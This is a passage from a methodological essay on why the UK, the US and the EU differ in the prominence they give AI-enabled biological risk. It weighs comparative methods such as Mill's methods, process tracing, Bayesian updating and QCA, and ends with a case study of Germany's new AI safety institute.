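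Priority is about shares, so biology's share of each testing body's work is a less obvious but perhaps worse problem for the claim. In Britain, the chemical and biological team has roughly 5.5% to 11% of the institute's staff. The American budget request lists chemical and biological threats as one of four uses of the money, so they get between 10% and 70% if each use gets at least a tenth. The EU's code also lists four risks, and the same assumption gives CBRN between 10% and 70% of the safety unit's time. Britain could easily come last. The comparison is rough, and Britain does better if only technical staff count, but it is enough to rule out the unqualified claim that Britain gives the subject higher priority.

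### Official risk registers and threat assessments

Some governments publish ratings of the dangers they face. These ratings are a useful outside check because they don't depend on the analyst's choice of documents, budget lines or weights. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a confidential assessment and rates risks by likelihood and by the impact of a reasonable worst case. According to the government's guide, the register contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios, with CBRN attacks and pandemics among the most significant.

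The guide doesn't list AI-enabled biological attack among those significant risks. It gives cyberattacks as its example of AI making an existing danger worse, and classes AI itself as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks and lists AI and engineering biology under different themes on its contents page. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI, a minister pointed to AI's place among the chronic risks.

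The American threat assessment of March 2026 also treats AI and biological threats separately. Its AI section covers competition with China, advanced chips, military uses and human control of machines, but not biology. Its section on weapons of mass destruction warns that advances in biotechnology, including synthetic biology and genomic editing, "could lead to novel biological threats", without mentioning AI.

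In its biological security report, by contrast, Britain promises faster work on defenses against "AI-assisted biological threats". That report covers only biological security, while the American assessment covers the most direct threats to the country, mainly over the next year, so comparing them would misleadingly make Britain look far more concerned. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan is a fairer match for the British report. It warns that AI could help malicious actors make harmful pathogens, and on this comparison the two governments look quite similar.

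The EU is harder to check. PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* describes a study of 47 risks that supports the EU's preparedness strategy. The study provides scientific evidence for policy, so its ratings would be weak evidence of the Commission's own priorities. The Brussels research center CSDS (2026) describes the EU's 2026 threat assessment as part of a turn toward long-term confrontation between great powers, with the emphasis now on territorial defense.

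A risk register also helps identify neglect, since a government that rates a risk as catastrophic but spends almost nothing on it is neglecting that risk by its own standard.

### The range of answers

| Version of the claim | Britain against the United States | Britain against the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Spends more on testing, relative to GDP | Yes, in published money | Unknown |
| Has more specialist staff | Probably | Probably |
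| Gives biology a larger share of its testing work | Unknown, and quite possibly no | Unknown, and quite possibly no |
| Has stricter law on AI developers | No, both score zero federally or nationally | No |
| Gives it a larger share of AI policy text | Unknown | Unknown |

Britain's spending as a share of GDP is between about 4 and 75 times the American share. The low end applies if the British team gets 5.5% of its institute's budget and the American center spends its whole budget on chemical and biological testing. The high end applies if the British team gets 11% and the American center spends a tenth of its budget on this testing. Counting the American center's loan in its budget cuts the low end to 2.5. An analyst could therefore write that Britain spent at least two and a half times as much of its GDP as the United States on publicly reported testing of AI models for chemical and biological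 misuse in 2025/26, while only the EU had binding rules that required developers to assess the risk.

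## What three cases can and cannot show about causes

Differences in prominence may have institutional causes. A government with many agencies, laboratories and officials working on defense against biological attack may give AI-enabled biological risk more prominence than a government without them. These agencies employ people who can judge whether a model's advice on biological weapons would work, and a new biological threat gives the agencies a reason to ask for more money. Officials who have spent 20 years working on anthrax are also likely to see chatbots partly in terms of the anthrax risk they pose.

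### What the explanation predicts

The United States has the largest biodefense bureaucracy of the three by almost any count. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments all run biological programs, in addition to the vaccine agency BARDA. Britain's bureaucracy is smaller, but its laboratory at Porton Down has studied biological weapons since 1940. The EU institutions probably have the smallest, since their health emergency authority, HERA, prepares for all kinds of outbreaks.

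So the explanation predicts that AI biological risk will be most prominent in the United States, then Britain, then the EU. That makes three predictions about pairs: the US ahead of Britain, Britain ahead of the EU, and the US ahead of the EU. Here is how they do on the measures of prominence that allow a ranking:

| Measure | Observed order | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Published testing money, relative to GDP | UK, US; EU unknown | 0 of 1 |
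| The same, if other US agencies spend an extra $50 million | US, UK; EU unknown | 1 of 1 |
| Specialist staff | UK first; US and EU unclear | 1 of 2 |
| Binding law | EU first; US and UK tied at zero | 0 of 3 |

The first two rows differ only in hidden American spending, yet the explanation fails in one and passes in the other, so one wrong number for one country can reverse the finding. If the EU also came last in the second row, the match would be perfect.

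Errors about the bureaucracies matter just as much. HERA's planned budget averages about €1 billion a year, close to BARDA's. An analyst who counts all of it as biodefense might rank the EU above Britain, and both of the explanation's testable predictions about staff would then be wrong.

A supporter of this explanation could object that law is an unfair test, because biodefense officials have more influence over budgets and hiring than over legislatures. That objection is reasonable only if the supporter raises it before seeing the results. Otherwise, supporters could drop every measure that contradicts the explanation, and no evidence could count against it.

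### Mill's two methods

John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843) sets out two methods for finding causes, which political scientists still use to compare a few countries. In the method of agreement, a researcher looks for the only circumstance shared by several cases with the same outcome. In the method of difference, the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it but is alike in every circumstance except one, and concludes that this circumstance is the cause or part of it.

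MIT OpenCourseWare's *Research method*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the methods of agreement and difference with a school nurse. If four sick students ate lunches that had only coleslaw in common, the method of agreement points to the coleslaw. If two roommates ate the same lunch, except that one also had coleslaw, and only that one is sick, the method of difference points to it too. Both methods work by elimination. Agreement rules out anything the sick students don't all share, and difference rules out anything the two roommates have in common.

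Mill's method of agreement could be used to look for what causes a government to pay people to test AI models for biological misuse. All three governments seem to do this, since the EU invited bids for outside help with CBRN evaluations. The EU institutions have no large biodefense bureaucracy, so the method rules out such a bureaucracy as the cause, unless HERA counts as one. But the method requires cases that share only one circumstance, and these three governments share many, including wealth, elected legislatures and having signed the Bletchley Declaration.

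The method of difference gives conflicting results. Relative to GDP, Britain spends much more than the United States on published testing, but both have large biodefense bureaucracies, so bureaucracy can't explain the gap. Britain also probably has more specialist testers than the EU, which has no such bureaucracy, so this comparison seems to support bureaucracy as a cause. But the EU's AI Office also pays less than the British institute and hires only EU citizens, and either could explain a smaller team.

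Mill thought that neither method could work on nations. His example was whether tariffs make a country rich. The method of difference would need two nations identical except for their tariffs, and he argued that nations which "agreed in everything except their commercial policy would agree also in that", because policies have causes too. The growth of biodefense agencies also has causes. The American ones grew quickly after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001. A country that had been through such an attack might worry about AI and pathogens even if it had never expanded its agencies.

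Seawright, in *Beyond Mill* (2018), explains the problem in terms of what would have happened otherwise. The true effect of Britain's bureaucracy is the difference between Britain as it is and Britain without the bureaucracy. Nobody can observe the latter, so the analyst uses the EU in its place:

True effect = Britain with the bureaucracy − Britain without it

Measured effect = Britain with the bureaucracy − the EU without one

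The measured effect of Britain's bureaucracy equals its true effect only if Britain would have had as many specialists as the EU without it. Suppose Britain has 20 specialists and the EU has 10, so the measured effect is 10. If Britain would have had 16 without the bureaucracy, the true effect is 4, and the other 6 come from things like better pay. If Britain would have had 22, the bureaucracy reduced the number by 2, perhaps because Porton Down hired some of the biologists first.

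Analysts often reply that the remaining differences between their cases are minor. Seawright argues that this persuades only people who already believe the factor under study matters far more than any other, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Lieberson's four assumptions

In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued that anyone who applies Mill's methods to a few cases has to assume that causes work with certainty, measurements contain no errors, each outcome has only one cause, and causes don't interact. He considered these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes, and all four are problematic here.

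The sensible claim is that a large biodefense bureaucracy makes a government more likely to give AI biological risk prominence. Suppose it raises the chance from 30% to 70%. If two governments have such a bureaucracy and a third doesn't, the chance that the risk is prominent in the first two and not in the third is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. So even if the explanation is true, at least one case won't fit the expected pattern about two times in three. If bureaucracies make no difference and every government has a 50% chance, the pattern still appears 12.5% of the time.

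A dispute about revolutions centered on this assumption. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued that foreign threats helped cause the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. When the political scientist Barbara Geddes looked at Latin America, she found seven serious military defeats that were not followed by a revolution within 20 years, two revolutions without such a defeat, and only one case that fit Skocpol's argument, Bolivia's revolution of 1952. Her findings rule out a law without exceptions linking foreign threats to revolution.

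But Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), pointed out that revolution followed one defeat in eight, compared with roughly one in 18 of the 20-year periods without a defeat, so defeat might raise the risk of revolution. The evidence is thin, because if the three revolutions were distributed at random across these 44 or so observations, at least one would follow a defeat about 46% of the time. A comparison of only three cases is even less likely to settle whether a cause raises a risk.

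Comparing the three cases to rule out causes assumes error-free measurement. Testing the explanation requires six judgments, one about the bureaucracy and one about prominence in each jurisdiction. If each judgment is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right 53% of the time. At 80% accuracy, the figure drops to 26%. Sekhon notes that a single error can lead a researcher to eliminate a true cause, because one apparent exception is enough to rule it out.

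Governments can come to the same concern by different routes. The EU covers CBRN risks through a general AI law, which it could have passed without help from a biodefense agency, but that doesn't show that such agencies have no influence in Washington. Mill assumed that each effect has one cause only to simplify his account of the methods.

He also showed how a comparison can miss partial causes. Suppose Britain's attention to AI biological risk comes partly from its biodefense agencies, which the United States also has, and partly from strong political support for AI safety, which the EU also has. Britain leads because it has both. Comparing Britain with the United States seems to rule out the agencies, and comparing it with the EU seems to rule out political support, even though both contributed.

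**No interaction.** Some causes have no effect unless they occur together. In Sekhon's example, permanganate and oxalic acid produce carbon dioxide only when combined. Biodefense experts may likewise make little difference to AI testing unless they have access to the models. When the Trump administration blocked foreign testers from the newest American models in 2026, British expertise in pathogens could not replace that access.

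### What defenders of small comparisons say

Savolainen (1994), in *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples*, rejected all four of Lieberson's charges. He thought they came from confusion over how researchers use Mill's methods, a failure to appreciate the purpose of explaining particular cases, and too narrow an idea of cause.

Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, distinguish two purposes of research. Statistical studies estimate a factor's average effect over many cases, while comparative-historical studies explain why something happened in particular places. Mahoney and Terrie compare the second kind of study to the work of a cardiologist, who can give better advice after learning what caused a patient's earlier heart attack. On this view, the useful question is whether Britain's biodefense agencies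 made AI biological risk prominent in Britain, and a large sample of other governments wouldn't answer it.

I think this reply is partly right, but it gives up the general claim that biodefense bureaucracies make the risk prominent, which someone would need to predict how other governments will behave. It also means that much of the evidence must come from inside each case rather than from comparison. Mahoney and Terrie expect cross-country comparison to rule out some explanations and process tracing, which uses evidence from inside each case, to choose among the rest.

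Another reply is that many comparative researchers study necessary or sufficient causes, and a few cases can refute claims about these. The American figure, if it is right, refutes the claim that a large biodefense bureaucracy is sufficient for high testing spending. The EU's AI Act refutes the claim that such a bureaucracy is necessary for a law that covers CBRN, unless HERA counts as one. Neither case refutes the weaker claim that these bureaucracies help.

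Confirming a necessary cause takes more cases than refuting one, but perhaps not many more. Mahoney and Terrie cite a calculation that five cases can be enough for 95% confidence. One way to get a similar result is to start with even odds that a trait is necessary, and to assume that otherwise each government with the outcome has a 50% chance of having the trait. After *n* governments that all have both:

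Probability that the trait is necessary = 1 / (1 + 0.5^*n*)

This gives a probability of 89% after three cases, 94% after four and 97% after five. But the result depends heavily on how common the trait is. If 90% of rich governments have a biodefense agency anyway, the 0.5 becomes 0.9, and three matching cases raise the probability from 50% to only 58%.

Mahoney and Terrie accept that changing the value of one or a few variables often overturns a theory in this kind of research, so they want researchers to eliminate measurement error in every case if possible. Although secret budgets remain a problem, an analyst who studies three governments can check each budget line and interview the officials, which would be impractical for 100 governments.

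Other defenders make weaker claims. Bowen and Petersen, in their *Introduction* to a collection of comparative studies, recommend closely studying three to five cases to find mechanisms of the form "If p then sometimes q". Seawright, despite his doubts about causal claims, thinks comparison is valuable for sharpening concepts and for developing theories of why a cause works differently in different places. This fits the example, where comparing Britain with the EU has shown that resources and law need separate rankings, though it hasn't shown what causes either.

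### How often three cases match by chance

Three jurisdictions can be ranked in six possible orders. If the size of a biodefense bureaucracy had nothing to do with prominence, and there were no ties, the rankings by size and by prominence would still match perfectly one time in six, or about 17%. Researchers often want a probability below 5% before they treat a result as more than luck, and a ranking of three cases cannot meet that threshold, however good the data are.

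Trying several measures makes a lucky match much more likely. An analyst who checks four measures of prominence and reports whichever one fits has a 52% chance, or 1 − (5/6)^4, of finding at least one perfect match if the measures are independent. Measures such as budgets and staff overlap, so the real figure is probably somewhat lower.

Yes-or-no traits are also easy to match. Suppose each jurisdiction either makes the risk prominent or doesn't, and an analyst lists ten traits that are really unrelated to prominence, each as likely to be present as absent. The chance that a trait fits all three cases is (1/2)^3, or one in eight. So:

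Chance that none of the ten fits = (7/8)^10 = 26%

Chance that at least one fits = 1 − 26% = 74%

With 20 traits, the chance rises to 93%. Allowing for interactions adds more candidates, because ten traits make 45 pairs. If only Britain makes the risk prominent, then on average Britain will have both traits in about six of those pairs, while neither the United States nor the EU has both.

It is easy to find irrelevant traits that fit three cases, even though real traits aren't coin flips. For example, Britain is the only one of the three where most people drive on the left. We ignore that because we can't imagine how it would affect AI policy. The biodefense explanation has a plausible mechanism, which is a much better reason to take it seriously than its fit with three cases.

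### More explanations than cases

Several other explanations for Britain's lead on testing resources are plausible. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023, so its government had a reputation to protect. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Britain also has no law on frontier AI, and it may spend more on voluntary testing for that reason. The political scientist Arend Lijphart called the problem of having many possible explanations and few cases "many variables, small N", as Collier (1993) recounts in *The Comparative Method*.

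Simple algebra shows why it is a problem. Suppose an analyst explains prominence with two traits:

Prominence = *a* + *b* × (size of biodefense bureaucracy) + *c* × (number of AI companies)

With three numbers to choose (*a*, *b* and *c*) and only three cases, some choice will fit all the cases exactly, even if neither trait has any effect, unless the two traits happen to be linearly related across the cases. With a third trait, infinitely many choices will fit, and the data give no reason to prefer one.

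Lijphart suggested studying more cases, choosing cases that are alike in most other respects, or reducing the number of variables by combining them or relying on a stronger theory. Reducing the number of variables helps only if the analyst has reasons for it from outside the three cases. Choosing similar cases has a drawback too, because similar governments often talk to each other and copy each other's policies.

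### Cases chosen because they are prominent

Analysts often study the United States, Britain and the EU because all three do a lot about AI risk and publish a lot about it. This comes close to choosing cases by their outcome, which the MIT slides advise against. Their examples are studies that try to explain wars or revolutions by looking only at cases where they happened.

Suppose 30 governments have AI policies, and 10 of them have large biodefense bureaucracies. AI biological risk is prominent in the policies of 3 of these 10 and 6 of the other 20. The rate is 30% in both groups, so the bureaucracies make no difference. An analyst who studies only the 3 governments with large bureaucracies where the risk is prominent will see the two together in every case, and could wrongly conclude that the bureaucracy causes the prominence. Including the 7 governments that have the bureaucracy but pay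 little attention to the risk would correct that impression, but they are the least likely to be studied.

Mahoney and Terrie answer that selecting on the outcome causes no bias of the usual kind if the chosen cases are the entire group that the explanation covers. They add that researchers can't define that group arbitrarily. Limiting the group to three cases would be hard to justify here, since Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore have also set up AI safety institutes.

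### Treating the EU as a state

The EU's institutions have a small budget but can make laws that bind companies in 27 countries, so the EU could easily rank first on law and low on spending for almost any risk. Its first place on CBRN law may therefore reflect the kind of body it is more than the priority it gives biological weapons. Comparing risks within the EU, such as CBRN and AI-made sexual images on the legal scoring sheet, avoids some of this problem.

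The analyst could instead add the member countries to the EU's total. France and Germany both have military laboratories that work on biological threats, so the EU's combined bureaucracy might then be larger than Britain's, which would change the predicted order to the United States, the EU and Britain. The analyst would also have to count France's AI evaluation institute and every other national program toward the EU's prominence. Counting national agencies only toward bureaucracy would bias the test against the explanation.

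### Governments that copy one another

In 1889, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs across hundreds of societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of these societies had developed their customs independently, since neighbors that borrow a custom from each other aren't separate pieces of evidence. This became known as Galton's problem. According to Wikisum's *Lijphart*, a summary of Lijphart's articles, he raised it as a weakness of statistical studies that compare whole nations, so a larger sample doesn't automatically solve it.

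The AI institutes are a clear example of how the three cases are not independent. Britain and the United States announced theirs within about a week of each other, around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to work together on testing, and later that year their institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including for biological capabilities. In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within a few months of each other. The EU's AI Office is a more independent case, because European lawmakers had proposed such an office for the AI Act before the summit, but its officials read the same research and deal with the same companies.

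If Britain tests for biological misuse partly because the United States does, or the other way around, the two governments are closer to one independent case than two. If they shared every trait and outcome, the three cases would amount to only two independent ones. The chance that an unrelated trait fits the outcomes would then double from one in eight to one in four, and the chance that at least one of ten such traits fits would rise from 74% to 94%.

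Copying between governments can also hide a real cause. Suppose American biodefense officials were the first to insist on testing models for biological misuse, and Britain and the EU then adopted the idea. Because all three would test for it but the EU has no large biodefense bureaucracy, the method of agreement would rule out such bureaucracies as the cause, even though none of the three might have started testing without the American one.

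## Getting more evidence out of a few cases

With only three governments to compare, a pattern in which those with large biodefense bureaucracies also give biological risk a prominent place in AI policy could easily be luck. A researcher can look for more evidence inside each government, in the drafts, minutes and emails that record how biological risk got onto the AI agenda. Splitting the cases into smaller ones or adding new ones also helps, although the extra cases are rarely as independent as they look.

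### Process tracing

Process tracing, which means examining one case for evidence of how its outcome came about, works best with a timeline. For the biodefense explanation, the timeline needs at least three dates: when the government first wrote about AI and biological weapons together, when it decided to test models for biological misuse, and when a biodefense agency first got involved.

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts evidence into four tests, which differ in how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence and from not finding it. Here is what each would look like for the biodefense explanation:

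| Test | Evidence to look for | If the researcher finds it | If it doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | A dated record that biodefense officials took part before the government decided on the tests | The explanation survives but gains little | The explanation fails |
| Smoking gun | A memo in which a biodefense agency asks for the tests, and a later draft that adopts the request | Strong support | Slight damage |
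| Straw in the wind | Biodefense jargon in the first text, or biodefense staff on loan to the testing team | Slight support | Slight damage |
| Doubly decisive | A full set of drafts and letters showing that the biology passage appeared after a biodefense agency asked for it, and that nobody else asked | Strong support, and the rival explanations fail | The explanation fails |

If the prime minister's office wrote the first British text and the scientists at Porton Down heard about it months later, the explanation would fail for Britain, however large Porton Down is.

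The same evidence can be a different kind of test under different assumptions. Collier's running example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which a timid man is suspected of smashing someone's skull. If timid people never do such things, his timidity clears him, but if they only rarely do, it just makes his guilt less likely. President Biden's 2023 order told the Department of Homeland Security to report on how AI could help people make CBRN weapons. If presidents gave such jobs only to departments that had asked for them, the assignment would be strong evidence that the department had asked. But the assignment is only a "straw in the wind," or weak evidence, because Homeland Security was an obvious choice anyway.

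Doubly decisive documents are rare, so researchers usually combine weaker evidence and eliminate rival explanations one at a time. This works only if their list of rival explanations is complete.

For the EU, published texts already give a partial answer. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so the CBRN passage in Recital 110 must have been added later. Its wording closely matches the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, published in October 2023. Two teams of drafters are unlikely to have written such similar sentences independently, so the match is strong evidence of copying. The biodefense agencies may still have been involved, because American and British officials helped negotiate the G7 text and may have consulted them. To check, the researcher would next need the G7 drafts.

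Many of the most useful government documents are not yet public. The public can't request records from Biden's White House until 2030, and Britain generally releases government files after 20 years. Failing to find a smoking gun by 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none exists, since it may be in a closed archive.

### One Bayesian update

Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, points out that no piece of evidence can make an explanation completely certain or impossible. Bayes' theorem replaces pass and fail with probabilities:

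P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E if H) / [P(H) × P(E if H) + P(not H) × P(E if not H)]

*H* is the explanation, *E* is the evidence, and P(H) is the prior, the researcher's confidence before seeing the evidence. Take *H* as "biodefense agencies got the American government to test AI models for biological misuse" and suppose the prior is 0.4. *E* is a record that one of these agencies asked for the tests before the White House decided on them. The researcher thinks the chance of finding such a record is 0.8 if the explanation is true. If it is false the chance is 0.2, since an agency might ask for something that was going to happen anyway. If the record turns up:

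0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44 = 0.73

If a thorough search finds nothing, confidence falls to 0.08 / 0.56, or 0.14.

Bennett's own example has the same prior of 0.40, but the chance of finding the evidence is 0.20 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false. The evidence is again four times as likely if the explanation is true, so finding it again raises confidence to 0.73. Failing to find it lowers confidence only to 0.36, because the evidence was unlikely to turn up in either case. Bennett's numbers therefore fit a smoking gun, such as a classified memo, whereas a record that ought to be easy to find is closer to a hoop test.

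The ratio between the two chances is the likelihood ratio. This table shows how confidence after finding the evidence depends on the ratio and the prior:

| Prior | Ratio of 2 (0.8 against 0.4) | Ratio of 4 (0.8 against 0.2) | Ratio of 10 (0.8 against 0.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

Raising a probability from 0.4 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of about 28, which is high for one document. Several weaker documents can provide it together, because the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Two documents that each have a ratio of 4 raise the probability from 0.4 to 0.91, and three raise it to 0.98. But if one document is a memo and another is minutes that quote the memo, the minutes add no further evidence.

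Evidence that fits an explanation can still count against it if it fits a rival explanation better. Suppose biodefense officials attended the meeting that approved the tests. The chance of that might be 0.6 if the tests were their idea, but 0.9 if the tests were the White House's idea and it invited every department. Learning that they attended would lower confidence in the biodefense explanation from 0.40 to 0.31.

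### Whether the numbers are just guesses

A medical researcher can estimate a test's error rate from thousands of patients. There are too few governments to do the same here, so the 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 are judgments, as Bennett accepts. He also reports that some methodologists think putting numbers on such judgments gives a false impression of precision. Zaks (2020) went further in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concluding that the method as it stands "introduces more bias than it corrects for".

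Multiplying the ratings compounds any errors in them. If a researcher rates three documents at 4 when they deserve 1.5, the result is 0.98 instead of 0.69, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the calculation alone.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, acknowledge that assigning probabilities involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness." To limit this, they suggest giving every explanation the same prior, trying several priors, or publishing only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own priors. They also recommend replacing "not H" with specific rival explanations, because the chance of finding the evidence if an explanation is false depends on what is true instead.

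In the American example, the 0.2 could be an average of two quite different numbers:

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the record | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefense agencies asked for the tests | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| AI companies' warnings led to the tests | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| The White House copied Britain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The record nearly rules out the companies as the explanation but leaves copying as a serious possibility, which the single figure of 0.2 did not show. Fairfield and Charman would also question the priors. If the three explanations seem equally plausible at the start, each should get a third, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.67. More than one explanation can be partly true, so a careful researcher would add mixed versions such as "mostly the agencies, but partly copying".

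*Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield 2021) answered Zaks by defending the method and clarifying how to handle several rival explanations. It is convincing on one point, that researchers who avoid numbers still make the same judgments without showing them. Two people who disagree about the biodefense explanation can compare tables and find that they differ only over, say, how often agencies ask for things that were going to happen anyway. Finding such differences is a better use of the numbers than reporting a 73% probability.

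### More observations from the same governments

Comparing several risks within each of the three governments gives many more than three observations. The biodefense explanation is a special case of a broader claim that governments favor AI risks which existing agencies handle. Cyberattacks and biological weapons have such agencies, but loss of control over AI doesn't. The American testing center's task list fits the claim, since its examples of risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British institute and the EU's code fit less well. The institute also has teams for alignment and human influence, and the code gives loss of control the same standing as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

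Comparing risks within one government holds constant many things that differ between countries, such as wealth and civil service pay. But the observations are not independent. Shares of a budget or staff add up to 100%, so when one risk's share rises, the share of something else must fall. Similarly, when one official writes a list of four risks, the researcher records four codes from a single decision.

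A change of government allows another comparison, because an election can replace ministers while leaving agencies in place. President Trump canceled Biden's order, but biosecurity remained among the testing center's tasks and the 2025 AI Action Plan warned about pathogens, as the biodefense explanation predicts. The same plan told NIST to remove misinformation from its AI risk framework, and no large agency was defending that subject. But misinformation is also a partisan issue in the United States and bioweapons are not, which is enough to explain both results even if the agencies had no influence.

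AI models also became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, so a before-and-after comparison needs a second government to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose biology's share of policy text falls from 20% to 15% in the United States after the election and rises from 12% to 14% in the EU. The estimated effect of the change of government is then −5 − 2, or −7 percentage points. It is hard to find a government that didn't change over this period. Britain elected a new one in July 2024, and a new European Commission took office that December, a month before Trump did. The Commission kept its president, so it is probably the better comparison.

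American states give the researcher more laws to study. California's and New York's laws on advanced AI both cover CBRN weapons, although neither state has anything like the federal biodefense agencies. So a government can cover biological weapons in an AI law without a biodefense bureaucracy, perhaps by borrowing the idea from federal warnings or AI companies' safety policies. New York's lawmakers agreed to bring their act closer to California's, so the two laws are not independent observations. A fair comparison would include states whose legislatures considered such a law and rejected it.

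### Germany's new institute

Comparing EU member countries reveals little about why governments pass laws like the AI Act, because they all share it, but their spending and national institutions do vary. Germany, for example, decided on June 8, 2026 to set up its own AI safety and security institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The government formally announced the institute's launch in Berlin on August 31, but a core unit drawn from two existing agencies was already at work by early August. The BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, covers safety.

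Pralle and colleagues conclude that the decision mainly concerned cybersecurity. CBRN risks appear only in outside proposals for the institute's permanent mandate, which the government has not settled. dpa-AFX's launch report, *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, illustrates "safety" with a self-driving car that brakes too late and a medical AI that misses a tumor. Germany has a military laboratory for biological threats, so its case is evidence against the idea that such a laboratory is enough to make AI biological risk prominent.

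Germany does fit the broader claim about existing agencies, since a cybersecurity agency runs half of an institute that focuses on cybersecurity. But the causation could run the other way, with the government choosing the BSI because it was already worried about hacking. The order of events helps here:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Germany endorses an international statement in Seoul supporting AI safety institutes |
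| March 2025 | KIRA, a German non-profit concerned with AI risks, registers its lobbying for an institute |
| October 2025 | A group of researchers proposes an institute with a broad remit |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts its Claude Mythos model because of its hacking ability |
| May 7, 2026 | Lobbyists write to the government about AI cyberattacks |
| June 8, 2026 | The National Security Council decides to create the institute |
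| August 5, 2026 | OpenAI registers its lobbying for an institute |

The idea of an institute can't have come from Mythos, because KIRA was asking for one a year earlier. Mythos probably explains the timing and the focus on hacking. dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reported in June that the government had initially had no access to Mythos, and that the digital minister wanted the institute to test models like it quickly. The May letter, *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), cited the British institute's finding that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks on company networks by itself. Germany's public register of lobbyists, Lobbyregister (2026), records that an industry paper went to members of parliament, the chancellery and several ministries on the same day. The letter and the paper may belong to one campaign, in which case they count as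 one piece of evidence.

To show that AI companies pushed for the institute, a researcher would need a company's request from before June 8. OpenAI's entry, Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), came two months too late, although OpenAI may have raised the subject informally earlier. KIRA first filed its entry, Lobbyregister's *AI Security Institute* (2025), in March 2025, but the current version dates from June 30, 2026, after the decision. A researcher should find the original before quoting its wording about threats to national security.

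Germany is also not an independent case. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* cites the industry group Bitkom as saying that the institute explicitly follows the British model. Proposals for its budget run from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, close to the British institute's £66 million. Pralle and colleagues write that until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend on what foreign institutes choose to share. If Germany takes up biological risk next year, it may be following British priorities rather than its own.

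### Other national institutes

A researcher could add every country with an AI institute. Ten governments, counting the EU, founded an international network of these institutes in 2024, and more have followed. Because all these governments chose to have an institute, comparing them can show what influences an institute's work but not why a government creates one.

They also learn from one another. If the average correlation between *n* governments is *r*, they carry about as much information about governments in general as this many independent ones:

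*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between governments is 0.2, ten of them provide as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, as much as 1.8. The equivalent number of independent governments can't exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, so at 0.5 even a hundred similar institutes provide less evidence than two independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but ten institutes that share test methods and meet regularly provide far less evidence than ten independent ones.

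### Qualitative comparative analysis

Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin, to find combinations of conditions that lead to an outcome. They list every possible combination in a truth table, place each case in its row, and then remove conditions that make no difference. For example, if governments with a biodefense bureaucracy and a leading AI company spend heavily on testing whether or not they have an AI law, researchers drop the law from that combination.

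Here is a truth table for three conditions. The outcome is high published spending, relative to GDP, on testing AI models for chemical and biological misuse:

| Large biodefense bureaucracy | Leading AI company | Binding law on advanced AI | Cases | High spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None | ? |
| Yes | Yes | No | Britain, United States | Britain yes, United States no |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | ? |
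| Yes | No | No | None | ? |
| No | Yes | Yes | None | ? |
| No | Yes | No | None | ? |
| No | No | Yes | EU | Unknown |
| No | No | No | None | ? |

Six of the eight rows are empty. Of the other two, one contains a contradiction and one has an unknown outcome because the EU has no separate budget line for testing. Adding a fourth condition, whether the government hosted the first AI safety summit, would separate Britain from the United States, but it would also double the table to 16 rows, 13 of them empty. A table with *k* conditions has 2^*k* rows, and three cases can fill at most three of them.

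Empty rows are common even in larger studies. Ragin, in *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research*, discusses a study of ten cases and five conditions that filled only 8 of 32 rows. In a simpler example, every country with a strong left-wing party also has strong unions, so we can't tell from these cases whether the party alone would have been enough to produce a generous welfare state. The same problem arises with biodefense bureaucracies, because both governments with large ones also have leading AI companies.

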